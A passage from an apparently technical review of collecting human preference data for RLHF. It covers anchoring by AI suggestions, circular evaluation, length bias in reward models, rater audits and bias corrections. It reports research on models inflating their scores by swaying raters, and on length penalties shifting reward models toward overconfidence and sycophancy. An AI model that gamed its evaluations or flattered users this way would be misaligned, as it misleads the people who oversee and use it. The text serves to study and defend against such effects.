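Schroeder and colleagues had no gold labels, so they couldn't measure over-reliance as Jain and colleagues did. A suggestion may remind someone working through 20 options of one that applies but that they had overlooked. But suggestions can also change what a study concludes. By majority vote, unassisted people applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19, which moved it from the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination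 to joint second.

### How a model can raise its own score

Developers also test models against human labels, and these tests can be circular if the people labeling have seen the model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its suggestions had influenced the human labels.

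A made-up case shows how this happens. Suppose GPT-4 gives an excerpt a label that each person working alone would choose 30% of the time. A majority of five people would choose it only 16% of the time, so the test would usually count GPT-4's label as a mistake. If everyone sees the suggestion first, and it persuades 40% of those who would have left the label out, each person chooses it 58% of the time and a majority of five chooses it 65% of the time. The test would then usually count the same label as correct. The suggestion raises each person's chance of choosing the label by 28 percentage points, and majority voting increases the effect to nearly 50 points.

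A test like this partly measures how persuasive the model's suggestions are. If the developer trains the next model on the assisted labels, the new model will learn some of the old one's tendencies and will appear to have improved when tested on more assisted labels. Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody recommends judging a model by labels it has influenced, but this becomes likely when people approve a model's output instead of labeling from scratch.

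Taking suggestions from a different model might not solve this. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched unassisted people's (0.44), so suggestions from GPT-4 would probably raise Llama's score too.

Agreement between raters can't show whether a model's suggestion misled them, because people who see the same suggestion will agree more whether or not it is right. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) describes a procedure in which an AI marks possible errors in a translation before a person reviews it. Reviewers ended up with 1.6 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.5 when they worked alone, and the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. They also agreed more with each other. The paper attributes this to the AI having primed them all in the same way, and treats it as a sign of better annotation.

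The paper also concludes that the AI missed few errors, because people rarely added one where it had marked none. But the lack of marks may have led them to search less carefully. Testing this would require people to look for errors without seeing the AI's marks.

### Values to confirm or correct

A suggestion's influence on people may depend on how much work it takes to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

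Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Some people had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

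The bonus and the early errors made no meaningful difference. Having to type corrections made people reject fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right. These people were slightly more accurate in a direct comparison, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but there was no difference in accuracy in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent.

A subgroup of 1,230 participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favorable views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. This suggests a developer's choice of raters can affect how much a model influences the labels. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so skeptics may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

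People noticed 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of figures that broke the written rules for what counted as valid. The experiment can't show whether people missed these errors because they anchored on the AI's suggestions or because the task was difficult, since no group extracted the figures without an AI suggestion.

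### Showing raters the numbers behind a preference

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to showing raters a reward model's score. Participants first learned a point system for a vehicle moving across a grid, in which each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. They then watched the vehicle take two short paths and chose the one that showed better behavior.

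Two reasonable ways to compare such paths are by partial return and by regret. Partial return is the total points earned along the path. Regret is the number of points the vehicle gave up compared with the best possible moves. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. Path B goes three moves toward the goal and collects nothing, for a partial return of −3.

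Path A looks better by partial return, but path B looks better by regret. The goal is nine moves from the end of A, so the best possible total is −1 + 50 − 9 = 40. It is three moves from the end of B, so the best possible total there is −3 + 50 − 3 = 44. Path A therefore has a regret of 4 and path B a regret of 0.

The researchers showed 39 people the partial return of each path, 43 people the regret, and 42 people no numbers. They didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but the choices of each of the first two groups fit the quantity they saw better than the third group's choices did (p < 0.01 for both). Agents trained on rewards learned from the first two groups' choices also usually reached near-optimal behavior more often than agents trained on rewards learned from the third group's choices.

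This is good evidence that a number on the screen can change which of two options people prefer, even when everyone has learned the same goals. But the numbers were correct because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated them from the real point system, which is why they call the experiment a proof of concept. A chatbot's developer has only a reward model's estimate, which the raters are supposed to help correct.

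They also tested two methods that work without showing people the true reward while they choose. The first, teaching people to calculate partial return or regret, made their choices fit that quantity better in the same game. In a new game, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because learning both the harder calculation and a new game tired people out. The second method, changing the wording of the question, had less consistent effects.

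People trained to use partial return followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Getting raters to behave more as a developer's formula assumes therefore doesn't always make their feedback more useful.

### Model help in real annotation work

Some developers already let raters use language models when judging preferences. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe preparing data for a family of open reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the data over about nine months. They could consult search engines and language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They were not allowed to leave the whole judgment to a model, and they were responsible for the final choice.

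Annotators also saw model-written notes on what the user wanted and how to judge each pair of responses. For questions with objective answers, a language model marked each response correct or incorrect in advance, so that annotators wouldn't have to ask for a verdict. They generally still read the responses. Liu and colleagues count the resulting judgments as human annotation.

To measure the value of the help, they had the same annotators annotate three similar sets of pairs and used each set to improve the same reward model. The model's average score on a group of benchmarks was 71.0 at the start. It rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 72.1 when they also saw the model-written notes, and 74.2 when they used the full procedure with search engines and language models.

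The full procedure clearly produced more useful training data by this measure. But it combined search, code execution and model opinions, so the comparison can't show whether annotators benefited from better evidence or from being told the answer. Liu and colleagues say that most preference benchmarks also get their labels from models or automatic procedures, so annotators who followed a language model's opinions might have scored well partly because the benchmark labels reflect the same opinions.

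Another of their comparisons may be circular in the way Schroeder and colleagues describe. On objective questions, annotators without language models agreed with the project's gold labels 81% of the time, while models given human guidance and similar gold examples agreed 93% of the time. But the annotators who made the gold labels had been allowed to use language models, so the test favored methods that also used them.

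The annotators can't simply have copied the models, because language models working without human guidance agreed with only 75% of the gold labels. On subjective questions, these models agreed with 63% of the labels, while people working without models agreed with 76%. The models may still have influenced the gold labels, but measuring how much would require a second set of labels from equally careful people who had no access to the models.

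Liu and colleagues know that their annotators used language models, but other raters may use them secretly. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. Their study was small and involved a writing task, and there seems to be no comparable figure for preference rating today. Wen and colleagues dropped some raters because their verdicts looked like ChatGPT's, so the problem also affects experiments in this field.

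A rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot will usually get back a verdict with reasons. In Jain and colleagues' trials, labels with reasons caused the most over-reliance. The developer also can't tell which labels were affected, so it can't check or remove them.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published trial in which raters see a reward model's score, or an LLM judge's choice between two answers, while rating preference pairs. Jain and colleagues tested fact-checking, Schroeder and colleagues tested labeling, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested pairwise choices but displayed correct numbers. Skywork's annotators had verdicts available when they rated preference pairs, but the study didn't vary those verdicts separately from the other help.

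A model's suggestions might sway raters less when they judge preferences than when they check facts, because people may trust their own taste more than their knowledge. They might also sway raters more, because a rater with no strong preference has little reason to reject a suggestion. If raters do follow an LLM judge, its biases matter more than its average accuracy, because errors in a consistent direction don't average out.

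In the earlier training example, unassisted raters chose the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. Suppose raters see the verdict of an LLM judge that always chooses the longer answer, and 30% of them follow it whatever they would have chosen themselves. If the rest choose as before, raters would pick the longer answer about 69% of the time. The 30% is hypothetical, but when Jain and colleagues showed raters a wrong AI label with reasoning, the raters got wrong about 27% of the judgments they would otherwise have got right.

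Raters would then choose the longer answer about 69% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.56). A reward model fitted to their choices would score it about 0.8 points higher than the shorter one, instead of 0.25. With β = 0.25, the trained model would write the longer answer about 96% of the time, up from 73% without the judge.

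## Ways of collecting and correcting feedback

A developer can counter a bias toward longer answers before anyone rates an answer, while raters work, after the labels come in, or in the reward model itself. The early steps limit what the later ones can achieve, because no correction to a reward model can separate length from quality if the data contains nothing that distinguishes them.

### Choosing the pairs

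The simplest precaution is to match the answers within each pair. The developer has the model write eight answers to a prompt, picks two of similar length, and puts both in the same format. Raters who like long or heavily formatted answers then can't choose between the two on that basis.

However, a reward model trained only on pairs matched for length gets no evidence about how length should affect its scores. When it later scores answers of different lengths, any length preference it shows may come from the language model it was built on. Zhang and colleagues' reward model still seemed to favor bold type after they had deleted every formatted pair. Balancing a whole dataset by length is also unreliable, since Singhal and colleagues got good results from it on only one of three datasets.

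The developer can instead randomize length by choosing at random which answer in each pair the model should write at length. Raters may still favor the longer answer, but because the choice was random, a regression like the one in style control can estimate how much. The estimate will include the effect of any useful facts that the model added along with the padding. A project could match the lengths in most of its pairs and randomize the rest, which would keep most of the length bias out of the labels and still measure it.

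Some useful pairs need no rater at all. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add "ties" to the training data. A tie is two equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, with each answer equally likely to carry the winning label. If m is the gap between the two scores, the average penalty for a tie is

penalty = −½ × [ln sigmoid(m) + ln sigmoid(−m)]

The loss on a tied pair is smallest when m, the gap between the two answers' scores, is zero, so training pulls the scores together. The strength of the pull is ½ tanh(m/2), which is 0.06 for a gap of 0.25 and 0.38 for a gap of 2. A tie therefore has little effect on a model that already scores the two answers alike, so Moya and colleagues pick the ties with the largest gaps. In tests with direct preference optimization, this selection reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection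 did, with fewer ties. Adding more ordinary pairs from the same source would only repeat the spurious correlation.

The method assumes that the feature is worthless and that rewriting an answer leaves everything else unchanged. If a longer explanation helps some readers, training on ties will teach the model that it doesn't.

### How many judgments an audit needs

Developers can test for bias by mixing counterfactual pairs into the raters' normal work. For example, a rater might see a plain and a padded version of the same answer, in random order and with no sign that the pair is a test. Raters who have no preference about padding will choose the padded version about half the time.

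Suppose the true rate is 56%. A standard test at the 5% level wrongly reports a lean in one of every 20 audits of indifferent raters. With 80% power, it detects the real lean in four audits out of five. The number of judgments this takes is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)]² / (0.56 − 0.50)² ≈ 540

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. At 50 cents a judgment, the audit costs $270. A 60% preference would take only about 190 judgments, while a 53% preference would take about 2,200.

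The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but 540 verdicts from a handful of people are not. If each rater judges k pairs, and two verdicts from the same rater have a correlation of c, the developer needs 1 + (k − 1) × c times as many verdicts. With ten pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the total rises to about 1,030.

Testing a remedy takes more data than finding the problem. To show that a new instruction lowers the rate from 56% to 50%, the developer has to compare two groups of raters and needs about 1,090 independent judgments from each. Testing one remedy for one feature therefore takes four times as many judgments as the original audit.

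An audit can also mislead because raters may notice that both answers say the same thing and start judging style. Raters may also prefer the shorter answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that human majorities chose the longer version in only a third of their pairs. Similar pairs can later be used to retrain the reward model, though in their study retraining clearly brought it closer to human preferences on only two of five features.

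### While raters judge

A single question about which answer is better leaves raters to decide what "better" means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, and telling raters how to weigh these if they must also give an overall verdict. They also recommend an "unsure" option, because the results of political surveys change a lot when people can say they don't know. They base this advice on survey research and their own data, and didn't test it on preference rating.

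A list of criteria can prime raters, as Hosking and colleagues' list of errors seemed to do. That helps if the list covers what matters, but raters may pay less attention to whatever it leaves out. Raters also need a way to check facts, such as the quotes from sources that helped Jain and colleagues' newer raters. More time should also help, though there seems to be little evidence on how much each additional minute improves accuracy.

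Raters' knowledge matters too, but a background questionnaire is a poor way to find reliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 raters. A short trial on the actual work, scored against gold labels, is a more direct test.

When a model assists raters, the developer can collect their own judgments before showing them its output. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators label short sentences by what they imply about the speaker. For example, "My wife is smart" implies an adult. The annotators see a model's labels only after making their own. Gao and colleagues adopted the rule because of evidence on anchoring, including Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, but they didn't test it, and no comparison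 group saw the model's labels first.

Having annotators answer before they see the assistant's suggestion is still attractive because it produces one label that the model can't have influenced. If annotators may then revise their answer, the developer can count how many changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one, at least on items with gold labels. The developer can then check with every batch whether the assistant still helps, which matters because Jain and colleagues' raters benefited less from it as they gained practice. However, people who have committed to an answer may defend it against a correct suggestion.

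At Duolingo, a senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Reviewing only disagreements can move labels only toward the model's, and it misses the mistakes that both made. The expert's random audits of other labels are therefore important.

Gao and colleagues also found that the labels annotators gave in the original large batches were nearly always right, but that for most labels, annotators caught only about half of the sentences that deserved them. This estimate of missed labels is probably too high, because the researchers had chosen roughly two disagreements with the model for every agreement, and had rewritten the guidelines in the meantime.

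### Raters who contradict themselves

Repeating some questions can expose careless raters. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel the techniques in formal proofs are, four raters each made 36 choices, three for each of 12 questions. One rater agreed with their own majority answer 28 times out of 36, close to the average of 27 for someone who guesses at random. The lowest possible score is 24, because at least two of any three choices between two options always match.

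The careless rater gave the same answer all three times on four of the 12 questions. A random guesser would do at least that well about 35% of the time. The other three raters did so on 9, 11 and 11 questions, and a guesser would reach at least 9 about once in 2,500 attempts. The careless rater also spent a median of seven seconds on material meant to take 90 to 120 seconds.

The researchers devised this check only after seeing the results with all four raters, so they could have dropped a rater whose answers they disliked. The reading time supports their decision to exclude a rater, but a developer should set the rule in advance. *PriorProof* also ran the check on language models, which scored 33 to 35, so passing it is weak evidence that a judge is right.

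In preference rating, comparing raters with themselves has an advantage over comparing them with an expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that raters may disagree with an expert because their tastes differ. In their model, a rater judges carefully with probability h and otherwise tosses a coin. If a careful rater picks the first answer with probability p, and each choice is a fresh draw, it follows that

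chance of repeating a choice = ½ + 2 × h² × (p − ½)²

Showing raters the same pair of responses twice can help identify careless raters, but only if the pair has a clear winner. If a careful rater picks the better response 95% of the time, a rater who is always careful will make the same choice twice about 90% of the time, and one who is careful half the time and otherwise guesses will do so 60% of the time. In a close pair, where a careful rater picks the better response only 56% of the time, even a rater who is always careful will repeat the choice only 51% of the time, which is almost the same as guessing.

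Repeating close pairs to check raters' consistency can also make a bias worse. Suppose 12% of raters always choose the longer of two equally good answers and the rest choose at random. Together they pick the longer answer 56% of the time. If the developer repeats these pairs and removes everyone who contradicts themselves, eventually only the biased raters remain, and they pick the longer answer 100% of the time. Finding biased raters takes counterfactual pairs, because a consistency check finds only careless ones. Reversing the order of the answers at each repeat also catches people who always click on the same side.

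Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, flagging anyone who matches fewer than 14 of their earlier choices would catch 94% of raters who choose at random. It would also wrongly flag about 9% of raters who normally repeat 80% of their choices, so flagged raters should get a review before they lose any work.

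Liu, Wang and colleagues also use such checks to set pay. In theory, a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality works better than one that depends on passing a threshold. As the number of checked judgments n grows, the developer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks at a rate of 1/n with the steady bonus, but only 1/√(n log n) with the threshold. But under a consistency check, a rater who always picks the longer answer would earn the full bonus.

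### Where the 18.6% figure comes from

The best-known result about removing inconsistent raters comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that removing them flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the result didn't come from repeated questions.

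Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, while panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

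Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. If so, removing the less consistent half of the raters changed about 11% of the verdicts. The rate may be lower for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts. They had a model write prompts at 11 levels of harm and took 64% of the final set from the middle three.

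The measure is also questionable because prompts on the same theme range from harmless to dangerous. A careful rater might give one question about self-harm a 10 and another a 90 and look inconsistent, while someone who gave 90 to everything on the topic would look consistent. The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others would make the labels stricter, but not clearly more accurate. Li and colleagues treat such disagreement as a sign of different values.

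Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence of real self-contradiction in PRISM, where some people rated an identical exchange more than once. One person scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. It makes sense to drop that question, since hardly anyone has a stable opinion about a greeting. In PluriHarms, one rater scored two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

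### Keeping a sample the model never touched

Schroeder and colleagues found that a model scored much better against labels from people who had seen its suggestions than against labels from people who hadn't. To avoid testing a model against labels it may have influenced, a developer needs to know which labels those are. Each record should include the exact assistance the rater saw, the model version that produced it, and whether the rater had answered before seeing it.

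The developer should also set aside a random sample for raters to label without seeing any model output, and use it only for evaluation. About 1,070 labels are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points. The sample has to be random because raters who label only the cases where the model had low confidence would miss its confident mistakes. Unassisted labels may be less accurate than assisted ones, but they are independent of the model under test, provided raters don't secretly consult a chatbot.

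### Taking length out of the score

If the reward model has already learned to favor longer answers, the developer can estimate how much the score rises with length and subtract that amount. A simple regression will usually subtract too much. In the earlier training example, the score was q + 0.25L, where q is quality and L is length in standard deviations. Suppose q has a variance of 0.1 and its correlation with length is 0.3. The regression gives a slope of 0.25 + 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.34, because the slope also includes the rise in quality that accompanies length. The corrected score is q − 0.09L, so the longer of two equally good answers gets a lower score.

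After training with β = 0.25, quality rises by only 0.36, compared with 0.40 if the score had been q alone. The average length is exactly what it was at the start, so checking it would not reveal this loss. The lost share of the improvement equals the square of the correlation, which is 9% here and would be 49% with a correlation of 0.7.

A counterfactual audit, in which raters compare an answer with a padded version of it, can give a better estimate of how much to subtract for padding. If raters choose the padded version 56% of the time, the matching score gap is 0.24. Subtracting that would remove the bias toward padding and keep the credit for quality that accompanies length. The developer first has to check that the reward model learned the raters' bias at its original strength, or measure the gap directly by scoring the same pairs with the model. The correction is also valid only if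 padding is worthless to readers.

Published methods differ mainly in how they estimate the amount to subtract. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the reward into a quality part and a part that rises linearly with length, and also balances the data. A linear term adds as much for the thousandth word as for the tenth, so *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026), by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, warns that existing corrections often go too far. Its more modest goal is that length alone should never make a wrong answer score above a right one.

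### Editing the reward model's neurons

Shinoda and colleagues designed a method called CIRM to avoid this trade-off without retraining. They look for neurons in the reward model whose activity varies with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. When the model scores an answer, they fix each of these neurons at its median value over 500 examples, so that it no longer responds to the answer. The edits affect less than 2% of all neurons.

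On the leaf question, CIRM scores the correct answer higher, at −3.0625 against −3.1250 for the other answer. That gap gives only a 51.6% probability that a rater prefers the correct answer. The benchmark RM-Bench tests the method more broadly, using some pairs in which the better answer is more stylish and others in which it is plainer. The table gives the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX.

| Correction | Better answer is more stylish | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
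|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

CIRM avoids the trade-off here mainly by changing very little. The fixed penalty lowered accuracy by 6 points on the stylish pairs, raised it by nearly 10 on the plain ones, and gave the best overall accuracy. CIRM did slightly better with the other reward model, GRM, raising accuracy on the plain pairs from 45.7% to 47.6%.

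The results after training are more encouraging. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the preference data that each reward model produced. With GRM as the reward model, CIRM raised Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%, slightly above the result with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Using the fixed penalty instead lowered it to 40.2%. But the judge was also GPT-4 Turbo, and CIRM didn't make the answers shorter. When the judge's scores were adjusted for length, the fixed penalty did best, at 44.5%, compared with 41.9% for CIRM. Which correction is better depends on whether the longer answers were better, which an LLM judge's scores can't establish.

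### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

A correction for length can work and still cause damage that the developer isn't checking for. Lamparth and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four training runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
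|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers 17% shorter, as intended. It also made the model more confident, less accurate on trivia questions, and worse at indicating when it was likely to be right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

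Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization pressure shifting from length to confidence. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A simpler possibility is that shorter answers leave the model less room to work out the facts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one small language model and one reward model. Either way, the damage would be serious for a developer worried about misleading raters, because people trust confident explanations more.

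Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding short answers may therefore also reward siding with the user.

They also tested a local regression on length across five reward models. On one benchmark, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but that figure pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared during training, four of the five models favored shorter answers after the regression. The regression in the RM-Bench comparison seems to have overcorrected in the same way.

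Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They recommend testing each correction on at least two language models. The developer either trains the models briefly with the corrected reward model or uses it to pick the best of many answers, then measures the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the output. This test can rule out harm only in the features the developer measures.

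### Correcting several biases at once

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for several features together. The method changes only the reward head, the last step of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. It first finds the directions in that representation that correspond to features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. It then calculates how much it can reduce the head's dependence on each direction without losing too much accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers. For a new dataset, it uses the answers and their scores to choose which corrections to apply, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

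Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena votes that conflict with style | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The largest gain is on a set built from Arena votes that went against the usual style preferences. A reward model that relies on style will score below 50% on these pairs, and random scoring would get 50%. The edited models averaged 50.8%, which shows that they no longer chose wrong answers because of style, but not that they had become good at choosing the right ones. The other two benchmarks are better evidence of that ability.

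Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two language models on an edited reward. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited one, and its quality score was higher with the edited reward (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). Llama 3.2 3B's answers became shorter than before training with the edited reward, and their quality was no lower than with the original. Sycophancy fell in both models. These scores came from Claude Sonnet 5, not from people, and the main results don't include confidence or factual accuracy, where Lamparth and colleagues found the damage. BiasReducer has passed more of the recommended checks than most corrections, but not those most relevant to whether raters are misled.

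### Replacing the raters

Because human labels need so much checking, a developer may prefer labels from a model. At Duolingo, labeling that used to take about two weeks of annotators' time now takes a language model about three hours. The model follows rules that the annotators helped refine. Models also judge consistently, and a developer can audit one with thousands of counterfactual pairs at little cost.

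But models can be consistently wrong. On Gao and colleagues' difficult test set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an F1 of 0.93 for recognizing female speakers and 0.44 for recognizing children. Models relied too much on single words, for example labeling a speaker as a parent because a sentence about someone else mentioned "mom". Their labels also depended heavily on the instructions. Without the detailed rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for recognizing meat-eaters fell from 0.83 to 0.24. When AI models do the labeling, the people who write the instructions have much of the influence that raters used to have.

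In preference rating, LLM judges can also turn a slight human preference into a nearly unanimous one. Testing whether they agree with people doesn't solve this if the human labels are unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if a judge reproduces opinions people never really held, its ratings don't reflect those people's values.

When a task has checkable answers, such as mathematics or code with tests, feedback doesn't need to rely on a rater's taste. Rewarding true correctness limited the rise in false positives in Wen and colleagues' study, but the check has to be more thorough than the two easy tests they used for programs. Many questions have no checkable answer; nobody can write a test for whether advice was considerate, for example. Ghafouri and colleagues note that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

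When a check can fully determine whether an answer is correct, developers should use it instead of human or LLM opinion. An LLM judge is reasonable for routine comparisons once the developer has compared its judgments with those of unassisted people on similar pairs of answers, including pairs where one answer has better style and the other has better substance. People should still decide what counts as a good answer when that depends on what they want.

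### A protocol for a new project

The steps below are in the order they occur in a feedback collection project. "Tested" means that someone has tried the step and measured a relevant result, perhaps in only one study.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Match length and format in most pairs, and randomize them in the rest | Partly tested: balancing whole datasets had mixed results |
| Collect at least 540 independent judgments on counterfactual pairs for each suspected feature | Tested as a way to measure a preference |
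| Ask about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, with an "unsure" option | Partly tested: lists of criteria change scores, but may also prime raters |
| Select raters by a trial on the real task, and give them time and sources | Partly tested for expertise and sources; only reasonable for time |
| Record a judgment before showing any model output | Only reasonable |
| Repeat about 5% of items, using clear pairs in reversed order | Tested on a small scale for finding careless raters, not for improving reward models |
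| Log all assistance, and keep a random unassisted sample for evaluation | The problem is tested; the remedy is only reasonable |
| Set the size of a length correction from counterfactual pairs | Only reasonable |
| Try the correction in training, and measure confidence, sycophancy and accuracy as well as length | Tested: it exposed harm that a check on length alone would miss |
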